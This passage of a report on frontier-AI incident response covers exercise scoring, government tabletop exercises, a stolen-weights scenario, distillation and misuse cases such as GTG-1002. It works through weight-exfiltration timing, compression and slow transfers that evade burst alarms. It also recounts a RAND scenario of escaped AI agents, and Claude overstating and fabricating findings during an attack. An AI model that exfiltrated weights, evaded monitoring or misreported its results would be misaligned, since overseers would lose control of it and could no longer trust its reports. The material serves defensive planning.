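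For each inject, the evaluator records when participants received it, who made the decision and when, what evidence they asked for, and whether anyone opened the plan. Tabletop exercises usually compress time, and the scenario may jump from 7:15 to 9 p.m. during a coffee break, so the evaluator should time each decision in actual elapsed time, not scenario time. The measured time is still a minimum, because in a real incident people also have to find each other.

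US emergency planners already have a scale for rating each objective. An after-action template from the North Dakota Long Term Care Association (2023) lists four ratings: performed without challenges, performed with some challenges, performed with major challenges, and unable to be performed. The points and rules below adapt that scale to single decisions.

| Rating | Points | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
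| **Without challenges** | 3 | The right person met the pass condition in time, unaided |
| **Some challenges** | 2 | The right person met it in time, but needed a prompt or an improvised workaround |
| **Major challenges** | 1 | The decision was sound, but it came late or from someone without authority |
| **Unable to perform** | 0 | Nobody decided, or the decision broke the pass condition |

Averaging the scores for executive decisions can hide the result that matters most. The evaluation form of the Secure Community Network (2024), a security organisation for Jewish institutions in North America, uses the average of the points as the overall rating. Suppose the fictional developer scores 3 on the first three injects and 0 on the last, because it restored the model to people the order still barred. Its average is 2.25, which suggests a good performance with a few problems. A safer rule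 is to choose the critical injects before the exercise and use the lowest score among them as the overall rating, which here is 0.

Scores are most useful for comparing a company's results over time. Two developers that each score 2 may have faced scenarios of very different difficulty, so a regulator should not use the scores to rank developers.

### The after-action report and the retest

The after-action report should explain each score below 3. If the deputy waited for the chief executive's flight to land, the plan may not have given him the power to act, he may not have known he had it, or he may have known but been afraid to use it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and rewriting the plan fixes only the first.

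Each correction needs an owner, a deadline and evidence that will show it is complete. "Review delegation arrangements" lacks all three and could be rewritten as "By 15 March the general counsel gives both deputies signed authority to withdraw a model, and each confirms it in writing."

The company then tests the same decision again, a step many after-action processes leave out. The scenario has to change, or participants will repeat the answer they now know. A second exercise might begin at 4 a.m. with a cloud company threatening to cut off the fictional developer's computers. The deputy would still have to act alone, but the rest of the scenario would be new. Retesting one decision takes well under an hour, so the company can do it soon after the correction instead of waiting for next year's exercise.

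### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In June 2024 CISA ran what it called the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and Scale AI, met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between their organisations.

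CISA did not disclose the details of the first exercise at the time, but has since put the scenario on its website. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described withholding details as standard practice for tabletop exercises. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that one purpose was to agree on vocabulary with companies new to the field.

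CISA later held a second exercise, in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together on AI incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency would use lessons from both exercises to improve the playbook. The finished version came out in January 2025. This is good practice, and a developer could likewise test a draft of its own plan with the people who will use it, then revise it.

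These exercises focused on cooperation between organisations. Their stated objectives cover information sharing, response procedures and gaps in incident-response plans, but not which executive may withdraw a model. A developer could therefore have performed well in Reston without having decided who has that authority.

### RAND's exercises with government officials

RAND has published more about its AI exercises, although the participants played governments, not companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario designed for 10 to 16 people acting as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled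 AI agents spreading worldwide.

The players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but wanted China's help with containment if an AI system had escaped control. They could not easily do both, so they also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Before an exercise ends, a developer's executives could likewise list the restrictions they would impose regardless of whether the cause was a hacker, a software fault or the model itself.

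Participants also said they would have wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, but they believed the United States had not done the work needed to write one.

The RAND report is a useful public example of an after-action report on an AI exercise. It describes the scenario, players, method and findings, but it does not assign corrections to anyone because RAND was exploring a problem and had no authority to fix it. Most of the players were also not people who would make the decisions in a real incident. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 33 were analysts and only 7 were current or former senior officials of the highest rank. This mix would be a serious limitation in a test of readiness, though it matters little for generating ideas.

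The participants in RAND's European series were closer to the real decision-makers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, run with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem. Removing the solution participants have been relying on is a good way to write a second turn.

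Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the discussions, though their summary lists seven:

- when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis
- how to act against a company the state has backed
- how to manage a risk that nobody can reliably measure
- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to build lasting institutions
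- which allies, or even adversaries, to share intelligence with

Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also relied on the developer's possibly biased account of its own model. Developers could build an inject from this for their own exercises, in which a minister calls two hours into an incident and asks how dangerous the model is. The executives then have to decide how much of an unfinished and unflattering assessment to hand over.

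### What developers rehearse

Much less is public about developers' own exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe (republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*). The executives expected a large cyberattack that would shut down banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

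An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, which does not mean it holds no exercises.

OpenAI's statement confirms that the company runs some kind of rehearsal, and the word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises. OpenAI does not disclose whether the chief executive attends, what the scenarios are or whether it changed anything afterwards. Outsiders would learn far more from an after-action report with the sensitive details removed. Anthropic's public account of the Fable 5 suspension includes some of what such a report would contain, namely what happened and what the company would change, but it is about a real incident rather than an exercise.

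The planning that Axios describes is mainly political. According to the article, the companies are concentrating on educating members of Congress because they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. An executive might practise explaining to a senator why banning advanced AI would be a mistake. A company could be very good at this and still be unprepared to decide at short notice whether to switch off a model.

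The two overlap. Officials will want information during the response, and in the Fable 5 case a government decision was the emergency. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, deliberately combines them. Its 2026 exercise, which included ransomware attacks on transport authorities, required coordination at technical, operational and political levels, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*.

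A company that tests containment decisions and the response to politicians in the same exercise should score them separately. Executives thinking about blame may play down early evidence or wait for their lawyers, and a polished statement to Congress should not make up for a late decision to contain the harm. It would help to put the containment decisions first and bring in the politicians afterwards.

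### Whether exercises improve real responses

Most of the available research comes from health emergencies. One unusually direct study concerns the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and sent 116 to hospital. Two months earlier, local health services had held two exercises. The first was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, staff practised responding in real time to a simulated bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals.

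Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 attacks in Manchester and London. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from Manchester responders, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and said they knew the plan and their roles, could adapt during the response and help colleagues who had missed the exercises. Many stressed that it helped to have practised recently.

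Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call this "strong objective evidence" that training and exercises improved the response. They mainly measured what responders thought of their own and their organisations' performance, and did not compare patients' outcomes with and without exercises. The tabletop exercise was mostly for commanders, who may have felt better prepared than other staff anyway. The study also cannot separate the effect of the tabletop exercise from that of the more realistic one a week later. Still, the study makes it plausible that people follow a plan better if they practised it two months earlier.

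Other studies have similar limits. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that a pandemic exercise had left them better prepared, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise are likely to say it helped. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, notes that countries in joint exercises reported a better response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But its participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them.

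*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on how to design exercises and found 15 relevant studies. Ten described a single exercise, often from its designers' point of view. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The review calls research on how exercises affect real emergencies underdeveloped.

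The United States had little systematic data on which health security programmes worked when *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* appeared, despite having spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002. Large emergencies are rare, so researchers have few chances to compare organisations that ran exercises with ones that did not.

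Frontier developers should apply this evidence cautiously. Exercises probably help executives learn the plan, their own powers and whom to call, because those benefits resemble what the Manchester responders described. It is much less clear that exercises improve judgement about ambiguous evidence, such as whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault or an attempt to deceive. Hospital staff knew what a casualty was, so their experience is weaker evidence about this kind of judgement. Learning the plan and whom to call is still worth a few hours of executives' time.

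### How exercises become rituals

Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that many companies hold exercises because they heard it was a good idea. He said that companies without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have no measurable result.

Skryabina and colleagues cite a more worrying pattern in health services, where the same lessons emerge repeatedly from exercises and real incidents because organisations do not act on them. They distinguish fixing a particular problem ("single-loop" learning) from also questioning the policies and assumptions behind it ("double-loop" learning). If nobody could reach the fictional developer's chief executive, giving her a satellite phone would be single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would also involve asking why the company had let so much depend on one person.

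Some of the features described above make an exercise less likely to become a ritual. A pass condition written in advance makes failure visible, and a retest shows whether the correction worked. Participants should not see the injects beforehand, and the scenario should change each time, as it must at nuclear plants. The evaluator should not report to a participant, since few employees will give their own chief executive a score of zero. An outside evaluator or a board member could do the job, if the company trusts them with details of its weaknesses.

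Shorter, more frequent exercises would probably help too, given how much the Manchester responders valued recent practice. A company could spend an hour each quarter testing one decision and hold a longer exercise once a year. The short sessions would also be easier to fit into a chief executive's diary.

Stricter scoring will tempt the company to write easier exercises if a failed one affects an executive's bonus or reaches the newspapers. To avoid this, the company could give the board every score but judge executives only on whether they completed the corrections on time, so that a low score on a hard exercise would not count against them.

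## Scenario: stolen model weights

Among the emergencies a frontier developer faces, the theft of model weights is the most like an ordinary data breach. Somebody gets into a computer system without permission and copies a file, which security teams already know how to look for. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) note in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that catalogues of attackers' methods typically cover attacks on a model, and suggest expanding them to cover harm that people do with one. Investigators of a weight theft can therefore start from the existing catalogues.

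Stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, and customers notice nothing. A bank can replace stolen passwords and card numbers so that the thief's copies stop working, but a developer cannot disable stolen weights. The thief can run the model on his own computers, where the developer cannot see what he asks, block the answers or close his account. He can also remove the model's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, made this point about openly published models in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and it applies equally to stolen ones.

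None of the deployment corrections in a developer's plan would affect the thief. Even withdrawing the model would cut off only the developer's own customers, so the response is most useful before the thief finishes copying the weights.

### How long the copying takes

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. The faster transfer could finish before anyone had decided whether the alarm was real. If the developer noticed the slower transfer after three days, it could still stop about two-thirds of the file from getting out.

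Developers can slow the theft of model weights by limiting the rate of outgoing traffic. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" controls of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It expects eventually to set limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. A cap on total outgoing data is stronger still. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that.

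A cap on outbound data also affects customers, because the model's answers leave by the same route as stolen weights would. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a user who receives ten pages of text a day generates about 240,000 bits of traffic. Adding one image a day raises that about fiftyfold. A company that sells mostly text can therefore set a much tighter cap than one that also sells images and video.

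A thief can also shrink the file. Brown and colleagues argue that he can compress it 16 to 100 times if he accepts a damaged copy and repairs it later with extra training. They measure this against weights stored at two bytes per parameter, so the range for the 1-terabyte file is half that, or 8 to 50 times.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
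| One byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 16-fold compression | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100-fold compression | 20 GB | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The evidence for the lower rows comes from models far smaller than a frontier model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression and retraining. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after slightly milder compression, although it received a twentieth of the retraining. The case for compression near 100-fold rests largely on how closely a bigger model's compressed weights matched the originals. There was no full test of whether that model still worked. Developers could reasonably plan around the middle row and treat the last as a worst case.

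Shorter transfers also give defenders fewer chances to notice. If security staff had a 10% chance each day of spotting the theft, they would catch a 9.3-day transfer about 62% of the time, but a 28-hour transfer only about 11% of the time. This simple model, which Brown and colleagues use with a much lower daily chance, assumes that sending more data per day does not make the theft easier to detect.

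A thief might instead take the file slowly, in parts. Spread over 90 days, the transfer would need only about 1 megabit per second, which an alarm set to detect sudden bursts could easily miss. To catch this, the developer has to keep a running total of the data leaving the data centre by every route. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than all of it. On that assumption, it is worth stopping even a theft that is nearly complete.

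None of these limits helps against an employee who carries the weights out on a drive. To guard against that, a developer needs controls on people, such as Anthropic's rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

### From the first alarm to a confirmed theft

The first sign of a theft may be unusual network traffic, a login at an odd hour, a warning from a government, or an unknown service whose model answers suspiciously like the developer's own. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm shows that a machine in a research cluster has been sending 10 megabits per second to an unfamiliar address for six days, or about 650 gigabytes in total. The cause could be a badly configured backup or a thief copying the 1-terabyte model. If a thief is sending the model uncompressed, the company has about three days left to stop the transfer. If the thief compressed it 16-fold, the transfer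 finished more than five days ago.

Staff should disconnect the cluster from outside networks but leave the machines switched on, because shutting them down erases their memory, which may contain the intruder's tools. They should copy the logs to somewhere the intruder cannot reach, then replace all passwords and keys together so that the intruder cannot return with one they missed. Delaying these steps to watch the intruder and learn who it is could allow time to finish copying the weights.

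To find out what a thief took, investigators compare records of who read the weights with the volume of outgoing traffic. They also check whether the thief took the software needed to run the model or the designs of its safeguards. If the thief encrypted the data, investigators may learn how much was sent but not what it was. A plan should therefore define when the company will presume that the weights were stolen. For example, the company could presume this if someone without permission read the whole file and at least 20 gigabytes of outgoing traffic remain unexplained.

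If a model turns up elsewhere, a watermark can show whether it came from the stolen weights. Brown and colleagues hid a signature in a model's weights that recorded where and when that copy was stored. The signature survived further training, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark also won't help if the thief never lets anyone examine the stolen copy.

### Who took it, and what they now have

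The thief's identity affects what is likely to happen next. A criminal may sell the weights or demand a ransom, while an intelligence service will probably use them quietly. An employee may take them to a rival.

Insider theft at AI companies is documented, though the best-known case did not involve weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The files in the indictment were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The case is good evidence that insiders can remove valuable material from a well-defended company, but weaker evidence that they could remove a very large file from restricted storage.

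Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI systems, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of these techniques. The transfer-time calculation doesn't help with such thefts.

To judge the danger, the company should look up its safety tests of the stolen version, particularly any it ran with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A thief with such a model and enough computers to run it could use that ability without OpenAI's restrictions.

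The company should also compare the stolen model with models that anyone can download. If one of those can do the same things, the theft may be a commercial disaster but add little danger to the public.

### Telling others and living with the loss

The American state laws require a report of weight theft only after it has led to death or injury, so early on the company usually has to decide for itself whether to tell the government. Calling early can help because officials may already be tracking the attacker, can warn likely victims, and can put pressure on a foreign state in ways a company cannot. But early findings are often wrong, and after the Fable 5 order an executive might fear that a call will bring a sweeping restriction. In a first call, the company can say just that it cannot rule out a theft and give a time for the next update.

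Other developers need to know too, because the same intruder may be in their systems. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as their second most important priority. Until trusted channels exist, security chiefs should at least have each other's phone numbers.

Restoring the company's systems does not restore its exclusive control of the model. The thief can study the weights indefinitely and may find ways around the safeguards on the version still on sale, so the developer should change those safeguards. The developer can also use its own copy to find software flaws that the stolen copy could find, and help the affected companies fix them. It has no comparable way to counter the help the stolen model could give someone developing biological weapons. The stolen model will add less danger as openly available models catch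 up, and someone senior should reassess that added danger every few months.

### Five injects for executives

The injects below continue the Sunday alarm. A designer would add time limits and pass conditions from the exercise template.

| Inject | What makes it hard | Decision forced |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunday, 2 a.m.** A research machine has sent out 650 gigabytes in six days. | A faulty backup could explain it, and disconnecting the cluster would halt a major training run. | Disconnect the whole cluster, or only that machine |
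| **Sunday, 9 a.m.** Logs show that someone read the complete weights on Monday with a senior engineer's password. | Nobody can prove that the weights left the building. | Tell the government now, or wait |
| **Sunday, 1 p.m.** The engineer is helping to lead the investigation and says someone stole her password. | She knows the system best and may be innocent. | Whether to remove her, and who takes over |
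| **Tuesday, 4 p.m.** An anonymous seller offers the weights online, and a reporter wants a comment within an hour. | Checking the seller's sample will take two days. | Go public, or say nothing yet |
| **Three weeks later.** The watermark confirms the theft. | A successor with the same safeguards is due for release in ten days. | Delay it, change it or release it as planned |

The first decision should have a low bar, because a false alarm means losing some research time, but the company cannot undo a completed theft. Halting research over security has some precedent. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its forthcoming Astra model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter controls, and many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. Those executives had time to deliberate, however, and executives responding to a theft at 2 a.m. would not.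 Researchers will also start to resist if a company disconnects its clusters every month.

The last decision, whether to delay the successor model, could go either way. Delay gives engineers time to replace safeguards that the thief can now study. But if the successor is good at finding software flaws, giving it early to trusted defenders might help them repair systems before the thief attacks. Executives should be more suspicious of the argument that they must release quickly because a rival may have the old model, since a release for that reason would do more to protect the company's sales than anyone's safety.

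### How well developers protect weights

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct attack methods and defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target.

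The report offered preliminary benchmarks, and a detailed standard for the top level, SL5, is still in draft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March for a non-profit task force. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

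The draft proposes keeping the weights in isolated "enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, even if nobody noticed the intruder. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and successfully compressing the weights would weaken that assumption.

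Some of what SL5 requires does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips fall short of the requirements, and they doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that does not mean either company endorses it or meets its requirements.

Developers' own claims are more modest. Anthropic said in 2025 that its more than 100 security controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not publish its traffic limit, a figure that would help an attacker, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry instead of committing Anthropic to it, although the company did not lower its existing protections. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,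 by the blogger thezvi, adds that the policy now covers insiders and recommends that the industry guard against them, up to and including the chief executive.

A developer whose defences are built to stop criminals should assume that a determined state could succeed, and rehearse what it would do afterwards.

### Distillation, the disputed case

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) describes distillation as legitimate and widely used. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, often through fraudulent accounts.

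On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that Moonshot AI had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text). They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

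In distillation, the weights never leave the developer, and the developer has usually sold the answers used for training. Brown and colleagues also note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the original. Several American officials and commentators still call distillation theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to "theft via distillation".

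Nelson and colleagues' definition of an incident would probably cover distillation that breaks a company's acceptable-use policy. Such distillation less clearly involves a loss of confidentiality, unless the distiller obtains something the developer meant to keep hidden. The agencies describe prompts designed to extract such material by getting a model to reveal reasoning that its provider never intended to sell.

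A response plan should treat distillation separately from stolen weights, because the developer can still limit the loss from distillation by closing accounts. Disconnecting a research cluster would do nothing to stop it. A traffic cap would not help much either, since a billion tokens of text are only about 4 gigabytes and leave as ordinary answers. Closing accounts has limits, because the agencies say that operators switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Stricter checks on new customers might help, but Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

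The agencies also suggest secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. If that customer were a hospital, the answers could hurt someone, so openly slowing or suspending the account is safer. A company that still wants to alter answers secretly should require executive approval, as it would for any other deployment correction that could harm innocent users.

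## Scenario: misuse of a deployed model

A developer is in a stronger position when someone misuses a deployed model than when someone steals the weights, because it can still examine the requests and close the account. But it first has to notice a few harmful requests among millions of ordinary ones, many of which look much like the harmful ones.

### How a developer finds out

Developers rely heavily on their own monitoring to detect misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The count excludes misuse that Anthropic did not detect, so it is a poor guide to how common such misuse is.

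Outsiders can fill some of the gap. A company that discovers an intruder can give the developer the internet addresses the attack came from, and the developer can search its logs for them. Police can also share addresses, though these may not help. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Korean police investigating attacks on banks in October 2026 had identified 28 addresses, but that most served to hide the attacker's tracks. Security companies and journalists also find cases. A plan should give all these people a way to reach somebody, even at weekends, who can search the logs.

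### Why one account rarely shows the whole operation

An investigator who opens a flagged account may see what looks like routine security work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers in the campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002 split their work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Honest security professionals send similar requests when they test their employers' defences.

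The attacker may also be using somebody else's account. A customer's software accesses a model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password, and criminals steal these keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a month-long campaign against European political parties and media that used only stolen keys. The attacker used the model at other people's expense, and the activity appeared in the developer's records under innocent companies' accounts.

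Resellers, who buy access to a model and sell it on, cause similar confusion because requests from many people can arrive through one account. An attacker may also use several developers' models, in which case each developer sees only part of the operation.

### Anthropic's response to GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

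Anthropic says it started investigating immediately. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It also informed industry partners and published its account in November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

Anthropic's description does not show how quickly the company responded. It does not say when the campaign began, how many accounts were involved or when the first victim learned of it. Anthropic could have closed most of the accounts on the first day or on the ninth, and closing them on the first day would have been far better. Anthropic does acknowledge that the attackers went unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, and that it eventually detected them because of their sustained activity.

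Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He also said existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations it had information-sharing agreements with.

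Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Klein himself said that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He meant that AI companies wanted rules that would favour them.

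These are good reasons to doubt how new or autonomous the attack was, but weaker reasons to doubt that Anthropic found and closed the accounts. Beaumont's complaint matters most for incident response, because an organisation without a sharing agreement got no indicators it could search for. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list indicators for several groups.

### Linking accounts and judging the harm

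After an alert, investigators look for related accounts. They can compare payment details, internet addresses, software and working hours, but a single match can mislead, since unrelated customers may share an office network or a reseller. If the attacker is using a stolen API key, the developer should disable the key and telephone its owner. Banning the owner would punish a victim and might break products that the owner's customers need.

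Investigators then have to establish what the attacker achieved, and they cannot rely on the model's own reports. During GTG-1002, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated them, for example by reporting login details that did not work. Staff who counted every reported success would badly overestimate the harm. The surest check is to ask the target, which is another reason to contact it early.

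### Banning at once or watching longer

Banning an account alerts the attacker, who may continue from other accounts, so investigators may want to find those accounts first. But attacks that use AI can be very fast. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, an intruder went from a stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If investigators had left that account open overnight, the intruder would have had time to complete the theft using the developer's own product.

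A sensible rule would be for the developer to block an account immediately if someone is using it to attack a real target. If the user is only preparing an attack, a named manager could approve a few hours of monitoring, after which the developer would close all the linked accounts together. Anthropic banned the GTG-1002 accounts one by one, which stopped each of them sooner but may have alerted the people using the rest.

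### Warning victims

A developer may learn of a break-in before the victim does. It should tell the victim which systems the attacker reached, when, and how sure it is of these findings, without waiting to identify the attacker. Some victims are hard to identify. Another intruder described in the 2026 report broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. The developer would have to warn the provider first, then check that the provider had warned its customers.

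### Deciding whether to tell the police

Some misuse is a sign that the user may hurt people, even though it involves no computer attack. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user who had described gun violence, but did not tell the police. Canadian police say she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the account, and some urged its leaders to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI decided that the activity did not meet its threshold at the time, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI says that reporting too readily can also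 do harm, because an unannounced police visit is distressing and raises privacy concerns.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria to cover people who don't discuss a target, a method or a time. Under the new rules, it would refer the same account to the police, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

Victims, families and school staff have filed 37 lawsuits, and the province has also sued. The plaintiffs claim that the safety team recommended telling the police, but executives decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved, and nobody has yet proved who made the decision or whether a report would have prevented the killings. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the case, points out that a company that looks for danger may carry more responsibility than one that never looks.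 It advises companies to decide in advance who makes referrals and by what criteria, and to keep a record that nobody can alter later. This is good advice for any decision in a response plan, especially a decision about a police referral, which courts may examine years later.

### The South Korean bank intrusions

Between late September and early October 2026, attackers stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. By 5 October, seven companies had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). About 25,000 of those affected were Shinhan Bank customers. The attackers avoided the banks' core systems and targeted less protected ones, such as those used by employees and loan brokers.

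On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free program that connects to outside AI models and tests computer systems for weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the attacker probably reached that model through a reseller or similar intermediary (The Paypers, *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, 2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6.

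Anthropic's part is less clear. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), a Reuters story, lists Claude among the models used. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) describes the attacker running GLM and Grok through Claude Code, so the use of Anthropic's tool does not prove that the attacker carried out the attacks with Anthropic's model. Both report that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

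Authorities had not definitively established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money.

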